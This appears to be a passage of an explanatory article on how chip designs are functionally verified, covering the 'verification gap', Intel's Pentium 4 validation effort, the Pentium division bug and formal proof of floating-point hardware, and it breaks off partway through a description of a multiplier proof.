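# The verification gap: how chip checking fell behind chip complexity, and what that suggests for testing AI models

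## How a chip is checked before it is made

Functional verification means checking that a chip's logic matches its specification before the chip is manufactured. Engineers at Intel usually call this validation. It is a separate job from designing the chip, and on a modern processor it is often the larger one. *Patching Processor Design Errors* (Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder, 2006) cited an estimate that industry spends 50 to 70 percent of its effort on validating and testing new hardware. Engineers speak of a "verification gap" when they can design or manufacture more logic than they can check in the time they have.

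Developers of AI models have a related problem because each new model can do more than the last and so needs more testing. In 2026 an engineer who helped originate one of the main methods of chip verification proposed testing AI behaviour in much the same way. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on what chip engineers did about their own problem and how well it worked.

### From specification to production

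A chip project begins with a specification. Engineers can specify arithmetic with mathematical precision, but O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, a lecture on Intel's methods, noted that the design intent for most other functions exists as English text, with tables, diagrams and fragments of pseudo-code. Designers turn the specification into an architecture (which units the chip will have, and how data moves between them) and then into register-transfer level (RTL) code. RTL looks like a computer program but describes hardware. It gives the value that each register, a small storage element, will hold at every tick of the chip's clock.

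Software tools translate the RTL into logic gates, place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. This produces one or more geometric patterns for each layer of the chip. The team then sends the patterns to the factory, a step called tapeout. The factory needs a mask for each pattern, a kind of stencil through which light prints the shape onto the silicon. *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997) put the minimum at 22 masks for that year's chips. The first working samples, called first silicon, come back some weeks later. If tests find a serious fault, the team corrects the design and orders another manufacturing round, called a respin. Otherwise the chip goes into production.

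A finished chip can have two kinds of fault. A manufacturing defect, such as a speck of dust or a badly printed wire, spoils one copy, while a design bug is in every copy because the factory correctly built a faulty design. Manufacturers plan for defects. The Association set its 1997 targets for defect density so that 60 percent of chips would work in a product's first year and 80 percent in its third. The factory tests each chip and throws the bad ones away, but this does not help with design bugs. Functional verification looks only for design bugs in the logic. Checking the RTL would not find, for example, a design fault that makes a chip's voltage levels miss the published figures.

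Test engineers in the factory have fault models, which list the ways a circuit can break (a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1, for example), so they can calculate what share of the listed faults a given test would catch. Verification engineers have nothing as good for design errors. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which succeeded the Association's roadmap, was the chip industry's joint forecast of its technical needs. *Design* (2001), its chapter on design methods, found no evidence that design errors resemble manufacturing defects and listed a realistic model of bugs among the things the industry still lacked.

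### What a late bug costs

Before tapeout, correcting a bug means editing the RTL and running the tests again. After tapeout, it also requires new masks. ITRS estimated the combined cost of a mask set and the probe card that connects chips to the tester at about one million dollars in 2001, and ITRS (2007) put it at millions. Narayanasamy and colleagues considered the revenue lost to a late launch the most important cost of a respin, and noted that a respin can introduce new bugs. According to ITRS, manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years and were much harder to predict.

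If a bug turns up after customers have the chip, the maker may also have to replace it. AMD recalled 3,000 Opteron processors because a particular sequence of floating-point operations could give wrong results, and Intel took a $475 million charge over the division bug in its Pentium.

O'Leary showed a chart in which the cost of a bug rises from a thousand dollars to a million and then a billion the later engineers find it, on a timeline that runs from RTL development through integration and firmware development to the finished product. As evidence that a billion-dollar bug was possible, he cited the Pentium charge and a 2003 analysis, which estimated that a similar bug could cost $12 billion at the sales volumes of that time. The chart's figures are round numbers from a lecture slide and are best read as orders of magnitude, but a millionfold difference in cost explains why companies will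 pay for a great deal of checking before tapeout.

Makers can repair some bugs in chips they have already sold. Many processors break a complicated instruction into a sequence of simpler internal steps, and the BIOS, the software that runs when a computer starts, can load a corrected sequence, called a microcode patch. A patch suits a bug that lies in one instruction, but the processor executes the patched sequence every time that instruction occurs. One fault in an AMD instruction appeared only under a very specific condition inside the chip, and a patch would have slowed every other use of the instruction too. Narayanasamy and colleagues judged microcode patches unsuitable for bugs that depend on a complex sequence of events. Other repairs disable a feature, and they give the examples of cache prefetching (fetching data before a program needs it) on the Pentium 4 and power management on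 an AMD chip.

A third option is to change the software so that it never triggers the fault. The computer maker DEC did this by keeping certain sequences of instructions out of every program. DEC could do this because, unlike makers of mainstream processors, it controlled both the operating system and the compilers for its processors.

### Simulation, emulation, proof and first silicon

Engineers have four main ways of finding bugs. In simulation, an ordinary computer runs the RTL as software. It is slow, but engineers can see every signal at every clock tick, and they can start as soon as there is some RTL to run. In emulation, they load the RTL into reprogrammable hardware, which is several orders of magnitude faster, according to ITRS. That is fast enough to start developing and trying the chip's software before the chip exists.

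In formal verification, engineers use mathematical methods to prove that a design has a stated property for every allowed input, rather than running examples. In 2001 ITRS judged that formal tools could not reliably handle large, complex designs, and that simulation could handle a design of any size but would exercise only a tiny fraction of its behaviour.

The fourth way is to test first silicon, the first chips manufactured from the design. These run at full speed and can get through more operations in seconds than a simulator can in months. By then the masks have been paid for, and engineers can't observe most of the chip's internal signals, so they can trigger a failure easily but have trouble explaining it.

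Any test has three parts: an input, a check that the output is right, and a record of what the test exercised. For example, an engineer testing a multiplier feeds in two numbers, compares the product with the answer from an independent calculation, and notes that this case had one negative operand and a result too large for the register. She would miss a wrong product without the check, and without the record she could not tell whether a week without failures meant that the multiplier was correct or that her tests never reached the broken part. The code that supplies the inputs, checks the outputs and keeps the record is called the testbench, and the accumulated record is called coverage.

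Proof changes the first of these parts because it covers all inputs at once, but it does not change the second. ITRS noted that a design can pass formal verification against an incomplete specification and still not behave as its makers wanted.

### Why nobody tests everything

Trying every case would be the surest way to check a chip, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of registers grows. A circuit with *n* one-bit registers can be in up to 2ⁿ states, because each register holds either 0 or 1. Ten registers give 1,024 states, and thirty give about a billion. A machine checking a billion states a second would take about one second for thirty registers but more than 36 years for sixty. A processor core commonly has thirty-two 64-bit registers, which hold 2,048 bits in total, not counting the core's internal queues and buffers.

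Inputs multiply in the same way. An instruction that combines two numbers of 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ possible values for each, so 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second these take 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the job takes roughly 10²² years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. Narrower operands show how quickly this gets out of hand:

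| Width of each operand | Possible input pairs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2³² (4.3 billion) | about 4 seconds |
| 32 bits | 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) | about 585 years |
| 64 bits | 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) | about 1.1 × 10²² years |

All this is for one instruction, with nothing else going on in the processor.

Faster machines barely help, because a machine a thousand times faster can cover a circuit with only about ten more registers in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024). ITRS used this reasoning to argue that emulation was not a lasting answer, since an emulator still runs its tests one at a time. It also concluded that, in the worst case, the number of states to check grows as an exponential of an exponential. Doubling the transistors on a chip probably doubles its one-bit storage elements, which roughly squares the number of states the chip can reach, and transistor counts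 were already growing exponentially with time.

This is an upper limit, and ITRS cautioned that size is a poor guide to difficulty. No known method could verify some designs with fewer than a hundred storage elements, while others with thousands were easy. Simulation also caught far more design errors in practice than one would expect from the tiny fraction of behaviour it exercised, probably because most bugs do not depend on one exact state. A mistake in how an adder carries digits, for example, will make many sums wrong, so a modest sample is likely to include one of them. The arithmetic therefore rules out exhaustive testing of a processor, but partial testing can still be useful. Engineers have to choose which cases to try and decide when to stop.

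### Where the "verification gap" comes from

The phrase "verification gap" comes from a warning about chip design in general. In the mid-1990s the American semiconductor industry worried that factories would soon be able to make chips that nobody had the staff to design. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) reproduced a chart of this "design productivity crisis" from a March 1996 review, showing complexity growing at roughly 60 percent a year and design productivity at about 20 percent. Spencer was speaking for SEMATECH, the chip makers' research consortium.

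The Semiconductor Industry Association's 1997 roadmap has more exact and more often quoted figures. Complexity, measured as the number of transistors on a leading-edge chip, had been growing by 58 percent a year, or doubling about every 18 months. Designers' productivity, measured in transistors per man-year, had historically improved by 21 percent a year for processors. Dividing 1.58 by 1.21 gives about 1.306, so the Association concluded that the number of designers needed for a leading chip was rising by 30 percent a year. At the unrounded rate, a team of 20 would grow to nearly 290 in ten years. The Association thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming inefficient and hard to manage.

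Later accounts often give different numbers. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, and Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* both attribute the 1997 warning to SEMATECH and put the two rates at 40 and 20 percent. The difference matters because at those rates the need for designers grows by about 17 percent a year, so a team grows less than fivefold in a decade.

Neither pair of rates measures verification separately. In 1997 the Association estimated that verification took between a third and a half of total design time, and warned that it could become the dominant effort before 2006. By 2001 ITRS was reporting that verification had already become the largest cost in design, and that verification engineers outnumbered designers by two or three to one on the most complex projects.

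Most of the change in between was on the design side. Tools for turning RTL into gates and for placing and wiring them had improved greatly, and teams had begun to reuse ready-made blocks. ITRS estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the advances made since 1993. This explains Foster's title, since the industry never felt the shortage of designers that the roadmaps had predicted. Siemens, which sells verification software and so has an interest in the matter, also credits better tools and reused blocks, but argues that they will not be enough to close the gap in verification.

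Reusing ready-made blocks may even have widened the verification gap. The conference paper *i created the verification gap* introduces the term by describing the increasingly large designs that reuse had made possible. ITRS had written in 2001 that ready-made blocks promised chips of unprecedented complexity in a very short time, but that the industry had not yet developed a comparably quick way to check a system assembled from them.

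## The Pentium 4 project: simulating a processor of 42 million transistors

*Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, published in 2001 by Intel validation manager Bob Bentley, describes in detail how the chip was checked. Bentley remarked that such case studies were rare for commercial processors. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and took more than a million lines of RTL to describe, and its designers could reuse almost nothing from the implementation of earlier chips.

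Intel began writing the RTL in late 1996, taped out in December 1999 and launched the processor in November 2000. The designers had largely finished the RTL by mid-1998. For the eighteen months before tapeout, they changed it mainly to fix bugs and rework circuits that ran too slowly.

Bentley started with ten people who had worked on the Pentium Pro, Intel's previous new design. He hired about 40 more in 1997 and another 20 in 1998, most of them straight from university, and at one stage the team spent a quarter of its effort on recruiting. The validation team found almost 5,000 of the 7,855 logic bugs that engineers filed before tapeout.

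### Several thousand computers

Bentley and Gray (2001) write in a longer account for Intel's technology journal that, apart from formal verification, all the checking before the first chips were made used simulation. A model of the whole chip ran at about half a clock cycle a second on the oldest workstations and at 3 to 5 cycles a second on computers with Pentium III processors. The finished Pentium 4 ran at 1.4 or 1.5 billion cycles a second. At 5 cycles a second, simulating one second of the slower version's operation would have taken nearly nine years.

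Intel made up for this by expanding its pool to several thousand computers, which scheduling software kept more than 90 percent busy around the clock. By tapeout the pool was simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week and had completed 2.384 × 10¹¹ in total. One computer simulating the full chip at 5 cycles a second would have needed about 1,500 years for that many, although the total includes simulations of parts of the chip, which ran faster.

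Bentley compared the total, 2.384 × 10¹¹ simulated cycles, to two minutes' work for a 1 GHz processor. The correct figure is 238 seconds, or about four minutes. In three years, Intel's computers had simulated roughly what a new Pentium 4, which ran faster than 1 GHz, would do in the first three minutes after being switched on.

Faster computers did not solve the problem of slow simulation. *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium*, a set of slides that Intel engineers presented at a conference in 1993, put the speed of software simulation for the original Pentium at tens of cycles a second. By the end of the decade computers were far faster, yet full-chip simulation of the Pentium 4 ran at 3 to 5 cycles a second. The comparison is loose because the two figures probably come from different simulators. But a simulator has to compute more logic per cycle for a bigger design, and chip designs had grown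 faster than computers had sped up.

### Testing the chip in six pieces

A processor like the Pentium 4 is also hard to control through the programs it runs. It splits each program instruction into smaller microinstructions and runs them in whatever order their data allows, so an engineer who wants two particular memory accesses to collide in a given cycle can't simply write a program that makes it happen. Bentley compared the attempt to pushing on a piece of string.

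His team therefore divided the design into six clusters of related units (one contained all the execution units) and built a test environment for each. The environment imitated the neighbouring parts of the chip, so engineers could send the cluster exactly the signals they wanted. Microcode, the stored steps that carry out complicated instructions, had its own test environment.

Cluster tests could start as soon as a unit had any code, whereas the team needed more than six months to assemble a full-chip model that mostly worked. A bad bug in one part of the chip also did not hold up testing elsewhere. Every change had to pass at cluster level before it went into the full-chip model, and each new full-chip build had to pass a short set of tests before anyone else could use it. Bentley and Gray credited this approach with a success: the project never had to stop new development to fix the full-chip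 model, as the Pentium Pro project had.

The environments took a good deal of effort to write and maintain, and they had a significant number of bugs of their own, which Bentley left out of the project's bug total.

Some tests did not need anyone to work out the right answer beforehand. To save power, the Pentium 4 stops the clock in idle parts of the chip, under about 350 different conditions. If it stops a clock at the wrong moment, a unit may deliver its data late or read a signal that no other unit is driving. Intel required the chip to behave identically, cycle for cycle, with this feature on or off, so the team ran the same tests both ways and treated any difference as a fault. A group of at most five people worked on power saving and filed over 200 bugs. The feature worked fully on the first chips made and saved about 20 watts under typical workloads.

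### Where the bugs came from

Of the 7,855 bugs, cluster tests found 3,411 and full-chip tests found 2,398, so simulation accounted for almost three quarters. Engineers found another 1,554, about a fifth, by reading the code, which requires no simulation. The remaining 492 were found through formal verification, checks that the circuit schematics matched the RTL, and several smaller sources.

The bug counts don't measure how hard each bug was to find. Formal verification found only a little over 100, but Bentley believed that about 20 of those would have escaped every other check before first silicon.

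Intel also studied how the bugs had got into the design. The largest category, at 12.7 percent, was what Bentley called "goof", which covered typing errors, bad copying and pasting, hasty, careless coding, and designers who counted on testing to find their mistakes. Miscommunication, such as one designer misunderstanding what another's unit would do, caused 11.4 percent. Flaws in the definition of the microarchitecture (the chip's internal organisation) caused 9.3 percent. Another 9.3 percent came from changes, usually to fix a bug or a timing problem, where the designer had missed some of the places affected.

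Rare cases that the designer had implemented wrongly made up 8 percent of the bugs. The study attributed only 3.9 percent specifically to complexity, although Bentley had no doubt that complexity also contributed to some of the miscommunication and flawed definitions. These causes are rather mundane, and they suggest that a bigger design gets more bugs partly because more people have to write more code and explain it to one another.

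The memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, with around 25 percent of the total each time. Microcode's share of the bugs fell from over 30 percent to under 14 percent. Intel had written the Pentium Pro's microcode from scratch because that chip ran instructions out of order, and it could reuse many of the same algorithms on the Pentium 4. The number of microcode bugs probably still rose, from about 670 (30 percent of 2,240) to about 1,100 (14 percent of 7,855).

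### What the tests had missed

Most tests of the chip's internal behaviour came from programs that generated random inputs within limits set by an engineer. Such a program can keep testing the same thing for weeks, so the team measured its coverage against a list of conditions that should occur during testing.

By tapeout the list held almost 2.5 million conditions inside single units and more than 250,000 involving several units. The tests had produced almost 90 percent of the single-unit conditions and 75 percent of those involving several units. Intel therefore sent the design to the factory with some 300,000 listed conditions that no test had produced. The engineers made sure these were scattered around the chip, and they asked the team that would test first silicon to target them.

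The team had written more than 12,000 new tests to explore the whole instruction set, replacing an inherited collection with little documentation and unknown coverage. When engineers measured the new tests' coverage, they were surprised to find that the tests had taken less than 10 percent of the paths through the microcode.

Many of the missing paths handled memory events such as page faults, which occur when a program asks for data that is not currently in main memory. These events take a long time to handle, and the simulator ran at only 3 cycles a second, so the test writers had reasonably set up the memory tables to prevent them. This left those paths untested. When the team changed its tests to cover them, it found several bugs.

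### Bugs per generation

In *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (2003), Bentley's colleague Schubert charted the logic bugs that Intel had found before silicon in each generation up to the Pentium 4, and added a projection for the next chip. The chart did not show transistor counts, so the table adds the commonly published ones for the Pentium and Pentium Pro, leaving out the Pentium Pro's separate cache chip.

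| Processor | Bugs found before silicon | Transistors | Bugs per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | 800 | 3.1 million | 258 |
| Pentium Pro | 2,240 | 5.5 million | 407 |
| Pentium 4 | 7,855 | 42 million | 187 |
| "Next?" | 25,000 (projected) | not given | not given |

In the last step, the number of bugs rose from 2,240 to 7,855. That is 3.5 times as many, an increase of about 250 percent rather than the 350 percent Bentley had described.

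From the Pentium to the Pentium Pro, the number of bugs grew faster than the number of transistors (2.8 times against 1.8 times), but from the Pentium Pro to the Pentium 4 it grew more slowly (3.5 times against 7.6 times). This may be partly because the Pentium Pro was Intel's first out-of-order processor in this family.

Cache is probably another part of the explanation, because it repeats the same small storage circuit millions of times and so adds transistors without adding much logic to check. *Intel® Pentium® 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (Singhal, 2004) described a later Pentium 4 with 125 million transistors and one megabyte of second-level cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, about 50 million of those transistors store the cache's data.

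A bug count also depends on how hard people look. The Pentium 4 team had new cluster environments, large-scale formal verification and a dedicated power group. The power group filed a bug whenever a power-saving feature did not work as planned, even if the chip still computed correctly. Some of the rise from 2,240 to 7,855 must reflect better searching, but the published totals are not enough to determine how much.

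Schubert estimated that bugs grew three- to fourfold with each generation, and 25,000 is about 3.2 times the Pentium 4's 7,855. It is unclear whether Intel ever reached that number. *Introduction to Design Verification*, a university lecture by McDermott and Warner (2018), reprinted the series fifteen years later, still listing 25,000 for the "next generation" and giving no final count.

There is one partial bug count for Merom, a 65-nanometre processor with a new microarchitecture. According to slides from an IBM Verification conference (2006), coverage work found about 80 bugs, roughly 8 percent of those found in the relevant period, which implies a total of about 1,000 for that period. Because this total covers only part of the project, it cannot confirm or refute the whole-project projection of 25,000, which is best treated as an extrapolation from three points.

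### Emulators and FPGA prototypes

Intel had already found a way to run far more cycles than its simulators could. The engineers on the original Pentium wanted to start operating systems and run real applications on the design before the chip existed. Software simulation was too slow and could not practically model an entire computer. A hand-built hardware prototype would have run at speeds in the megahertz range, but they judged that it would take about as much effort as designing the processor, and it would be hard to change afterwards.

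They chose emulators made by Quickturn. They translated the RTL into gates and spread it over 14 machines, with seven for the integer logic, four for the caches and three for the floating-point unit. They put large memories on separate boards. The emulated design ran at 300,000 cycles a second, around ten thousand times faster than their simulation.

Intel's Pentium engineers used this system to boot all the major operating systems and run dozens of applications, and they found several processor bugs and operating-system incompatibilities. They estimated that the system brought the Pentium to market a few months sooner. They also reported running trillions of cycles before first silicon, several times more than the Pentium 4 team simulated with several thousand computers at the end of the decade. One trillion cycles takes about 39 days at the system's speed.

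Engineers can now also load a design into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. *GSIM* (2025), a paper on faster simulation, compares FPGA prototypes with emulators and software simulation. FPGA prototypes are the fastest of the three but offer limited tools for debugging. Emulators are fast and good for debugging, but extremely expensive. Software simulation remains the most widely used, even though a popular open-source simulator typically runs large designs at only a few thousand cycles a second.

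*CCSS* (2025), which proposes special hardware for simulation, notes that a processor may need 700 million cycles to boot an operating system. Dividing that number by each simulation speed gives the boot times below.

| Way of running the design | Cycles per second | Time for 700 million cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 full-chip simulation, on Pentium III computers | 3 to 5 | 4.4 to 7.4 years |
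| The same, on the first Pentium 4 computers | about 15 | about 18 months |
| Open-source simulator on a large processor, 2025 | about 3,000 | 2.7 days |
| Pentium emulator, 1993 | 300,000 | 39 minutes |
| A finished Pentium 4 | 1.5 billion | half a second |

The table shows only orders of magnitude, because the rows describe different designs and large designs simulate more slowly than small ones. It also leaves out preparation time. Translating RTL for simulation on an ordinary computer is quick, but preparing it for an FPGA takes much longer, which matters to a designer who is still changing the code several times a day.

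*Late Breaking Results* (2026) introduced CHESSY, an open-source system that combines software models with a design running on an FPGA. It ran more than a thousand times faster than RTL simulation and, on realistic applications, took at most twice as long as an FPGA alone.

The largest recent claim comes from Siemens, which makes the equipment. In April 2026 it announced that it and the chip designer NVIDIA had run tens of trillions of cycles in a few days on its FPGA prototyping system, before the first chips were made (Siemens, 2026). Siemens said this had previously been considered impossible. Intel had claimed trillions of cycles in 1993, so the new part must be doing it within days and for today's much larger AI chips. Siemens gave neither the speed nor the number of prototypes. A single prototype would have needed to run about 39 million cycles a second to complete ten trillion in three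 days, though several in parallel could each have run more slowly.

Ten trillion cycles is about 42 times the Pentium 4 simulation total. A 1 GHz chip would run that many in under three hours.

### What more cycles could not fix

The original Pentium went on sale with the division bug even though it had been emulated for trillions of cycles. Three of the 14 emulators had been running its floating-point unit. Booting operating systems and running applications used the divider but did not reveal that some of its answers were wrong.

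The first manufactured chips let the Pentium 4 team test at full speed. Intel built a tool called Pipe-X that generated random sequences of instructions, which Bentley and Gray likened to programs that no sane person would write. A software model of the processor computed what each sequence should leave in memory, and then the engineers ran the sequence on the real chip and compared the results. The team ran about 10 billion of these tests, each 10,000 instructions long, up from about 10 million random tests on all versions of the Pentium II and Pentium III combined.

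Much of the improvement came from the tests themselves. Truly random instructions tend to cause an error or a jump almost at once, and older tools typically ran only 3 to 20 instructions before something interrupted the chip's pipeline, the series of stages that instructions pass through. Tests that kept stopping would never fill the Pentium 4's unusually long pipeline, but Pipe-X could keep it full. Pipe-X also produced almost no false alarms, which mattered because engineers have to investigate every failure to learn whether it is real.

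Finding the causes of failures took longer than triggering them, because the engineers could see little inside the chip and many bugs vanished when someone paused the program near the point of failure. For the most intermittent bugs, almost the only method that worked was to record the traffic on the bus connecting the processor to the rest of the computer, turn it back into a program and run that on a hardware-accelerated model of the RTL, where the engineers could see the internal signals. Bentley and Gray wrote that debugging had historically been the main limit on the speed of this stage.

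Some bugs are too rare for random testing to find in practice. One bug the Pentium 4 team found by formal verification was a rounding error in the multiplier that random operands would have triggered about once in 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications, or once in roughly 16,000 years at a billion multiplications a second.

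## From the Pentium division bug to proof on the Core i7

The division bug that went undetected during emulation of the original Pentium came from wrong entries in a small table inside the floating-point unit. Intel formed a research group for formal verification in early 1995, a few months after the bug became public. By the late 2000s, with the Core i7, Intel's engineers were using proof in place of most testing for one large part of a processor.

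### How the Pentium divided

The 486, Intel's previous processor, divided much as people do on paper, but in binary, and produced one bit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. It produced two bits, or one base-4 digit, per cycle.

At each step the divider holds the divisor, *d*, and a partial remainder, *p*, which is the amount still to be divided. It chooses a quotient digit, *q*, subtracts *q* times *d*, and multiplies what is left by 4 to get ready for the next digit:

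new *p* = 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*)

The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the divider correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. To divide 1 by 1.5, for example, it can start with the digit 1, although 1.5 does not go into 1. The partial remainder is then 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2. The next digit is −1, which gives 4 × (−2 + 1.5) = −2 again, so every later digit is also −1. The answer is 1 − 1/4 − 1/16 − 1/64 − ..., which equals 2/3.

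Each choice must be nearly right, because all the later digits together can add or subtract at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + ..., or 2/3 of a unit in the current place. If *p*/*d* is 1.5, the divider can choose either 1 or 2, but if it is 2.5, the divider must choose 2. As long as every choice is valid, *p*/*d* never goes above 8/3.

Since an approximate choice is good enough, the Pentium looked up each quotient digit in a table, using only the leading four bits of the divisor and seven of the partial remainder. The table therefore had 2¹¹, or 2,048, entries. Intel put 0 in the entries that the divider should never reach.

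### The missing entries

Ken Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip's transistors under a microscope, worked out the logic they implemented and reconstructed all 2,048 entries in the table. Sixteen entries at the table's upper edge held 0 instead of 2, but the divider could reach only five of them.

When a division reached one of the missing table entries, the current digit and those after it had to add up to nearly 8/3, counted in units of the current digit. The chip took 0 from the table for the current digit, and the later digits could add at most 2/3, so the answer came out too small.

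Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at another company, built a model of the faulty divider and used it to find a division with a large error. The correct value of 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is 1.333820449, but the Pentium returned 1.333739069. Multiplying the wrong answer by the divisor gives a number 256 short of 4,195,835.

Scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the divisor in binary is 1.0111111 followed by more ones. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that every divisor at risk has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10 after the point. He also proved that the worst absolute error, for numbers between 1 and 2, is on the order of 0.00001. The error is small because a division has to go through nine particular steps to reach a bad cell, and one unit in the ninth digit is worth only about 0.000015.

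### Two explanations

To save time, the divider did not finish its additions at every step. It kept the partial remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries still to be added, and added only their leading bits to look up a digit in the table. This could drop a carry from the lower bits, so the divider sometimes read the table one cell too low, an error of 1/8 in *p*. The table therefore had to hold a valid digit in both the right cell and the one below it, which meant lowering some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8 and leaving others alone. Shirriff concluded that Intel had lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. The effect of dropped carries was already well known, and papers on SRT had described it.

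Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), gave a different cause. According to the paper, the engineers generated the table and then wrote a script to load it into the chip's hardware, but an error in the script left out a few entries.

Shirriff's explanation fits the chip better. The upper edge of the filled region follows the wrongly lowered boundary as closely as possible across the whole table, which a copying error would be unlikely to produce. He suspects that the "script" was the program that calculated the table, in which case Intel's statement was technically true but misleading. The photographs are good evidence of which entries were missing, but weaker evidence of who did what at Intel.

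Robert Colwell, the architect of the Pentium Pro, told a third story in a book. In his version, managers pressed engineers to shrink the table shortly before release, and the testers trusted a faulty proof that the change was safe. Willamette University's *The Pentium Problem* also mentions a claim that someone had wrongly proved the entries unnecessary. Shirriff rejects Colwell's version because it has the Pentium inheriting its table from the 486, which had no such table. He also notes that the hardware holding the Pentium's table had eight unused rows, so space was not short.

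Whichever story is right, nobody compared the table with an independent statement of what it should contain. The Pentium had a circuit for testing the table, which stepped through every address and computed a checksum of the results. This test would have caught a broken transistor, but it could not catch the bug because it only checked that the table held the values in Intel's design, and those values were wrong.

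### Why tests missed it, and what it cost

The Pentium bug affected about one random division in nine billion. The chip produced two bits of the result per cycle, so a division with a 64-bit result took at least 32 cycles, and nine billion divisions would take about 290 billion cycles. A software simulator running 100 cycles a second would need about 90 years to run them. The Pentium emulator, at 300,000 cycles a second, would need about 11 days, and a finished 60 MHz Pentium about 80 minutes.

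So simulation could not have found the bug, but the emulator or first silicon could have. Intel had emulated more than enough cycles, but the emulator was running operating systems and applications, which do not check their own arithmetic. To catch the bug, the engineers would have had to run billions of random divisions and compare each answer with one from another source, such as a 486.

Intel's testing found the bug in May 1994, after the chip had gone on sale, and the company quietly corrected later chips. The number theorist Thomas Nicely found it independently in October while summing the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. His page at the University of Lynchburg describes a program that calculates these sums by two different methods as a check. Three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, and his older computers gave the right one.

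Intel said that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated that some customers would encounter one every few days, and it stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked, which led to the $475 million charge. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel's estimate and thinks IBM chose numbers likely to trigger the fault. But the bug was easy to demonstrate because the same division failed every time, which made it hard for Intel to reassure people.

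Intel's repair filled the missing cells and all the unused ones with 2. This removed the jagged upper edge, so the hardware needed 74 rows of logic instead of the original 112.

### Bugs that no amount of testing would reach

The Pentium 4's multiplier bug affected one in 5 × 10²⁰ random multiplications, making it more than 50 billion times rarer than the division bug. When a product is too long to fit, the hardware drops the lowest bits and, so that it can round correctly, sets a "sticky bit" if any of them was a 1. In "round up" mode the Pentium 4 sometimes set this bit wrongly. This happened only when the lowest 1 in each operand had 14 zeros immediately above it and the positions of those two 1s added up to 54. Testers would be unlikely to think of checking this case. Bentley also described a bug in the adder, which signalled a carry that had not occurred for one specific combination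 of operands. He thought that either bug could also have escaped testing of the finished chips and led to a recall like the Pentium's.

Intel had worked up to this in stages. According to a timeline by O'Leary, its researchers checked parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 a bug was discovered in that chip's instruction for storing a floating-point number as an integer, and by the end of 1998 the researchers had verified the whole unit. The Pentium 4 was the first project to use proof as part of normal development. Its engineers concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier products had shipped with bugs.

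By tapeout the team had more than 10,000 proofs, which it had to rerun as the design changed. Writing two years later, Schubert reported about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs, compared with Bentley's count of about 20. He also reported that nobody had yet found a design error in the areas his team had verified.

Schubert also gave an example from outside arithmetic, a deadlock that developed over 21 clock cycles because units written by different designers were each waiting for resources. He pointed out that designers mostly work on their own areas, and that it's nearly impossible for them to think through every sequence that long.

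### Three ways to prove something about a circuit

In symbolic simulation, the engineer feeds a circuit letters instead of numbers. A small circuit that adds two bits, *p* and *q*, should produce a carry of "*p* and *q*" and a sum of "*p* or *q*, but not both". Simulating it once gives a formula for each output, and software checks that both match the expected formulas for every value of *p* and *q*, which replaces four ordinary tests. For two 64-bit inputs, one symbolic run can replace 2¹²⁸ tests, if the formulas stay small enough to handle. Intel's tool can also give a signal the value "unknown", which simplifies the formulas wherever the signal does not matter.

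In model checking, software explores every state a circuit can reach to check whether a property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", holds over time. This suits control logic, where the output may depend on a long history. But the software soon runs out of memory as circuits get bigger.

Theorem proving is closer to ordinary mathematics. A person constructs the argument, and software checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Because theorem proving does not have to enumerate states, it can handle very large problems, but it takes a lot of skilled labour.

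Verifying a multiplier takes more than one of these methods. Symbolic simulation usually stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, and for multiplication these grow exponentially with operand width, whatever the variable order. Kaivola and Narasimhan avoided this problem in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier* (2002) by splitting the proof at a natural place in the circuit.

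The split follows long multiplication. To multiply 347 by 26, one works out 6 × 347 = 2,082 and 2 × 347 = 694, shifts the second result one place and adds, giving 9,022. The hardware does the same with binary digits. It breaks operand *B* into digits *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on, multiplies *A* by each digit, and adds up the shifted results, which engineers call partial products. The proof then has these steps:

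1. Show by symbolic simulation that each partial product equals *A* × *b*ₙ. Each check involves only one digit of *B*, so the formulas stay small.
2. Cut the wires between the two halves of the circuit and treat the partial products as arbitrary numbers within their allowed ranges. Show that the output equals their shifted sum, correctly rounded. This part of the circuit only adds and rounds, so the formulas are again manageable.
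3. Prove that these statements about strings of bits imply the corresponding statements about ordinary numbers.
4. Use algebra to join them. Because *B* is the shifted sum of its digits, the shifted sum of all the *A* × *b*ₙ equals *A* × *B*, so the circuit's output is *A* × *B*, correctly rounded.

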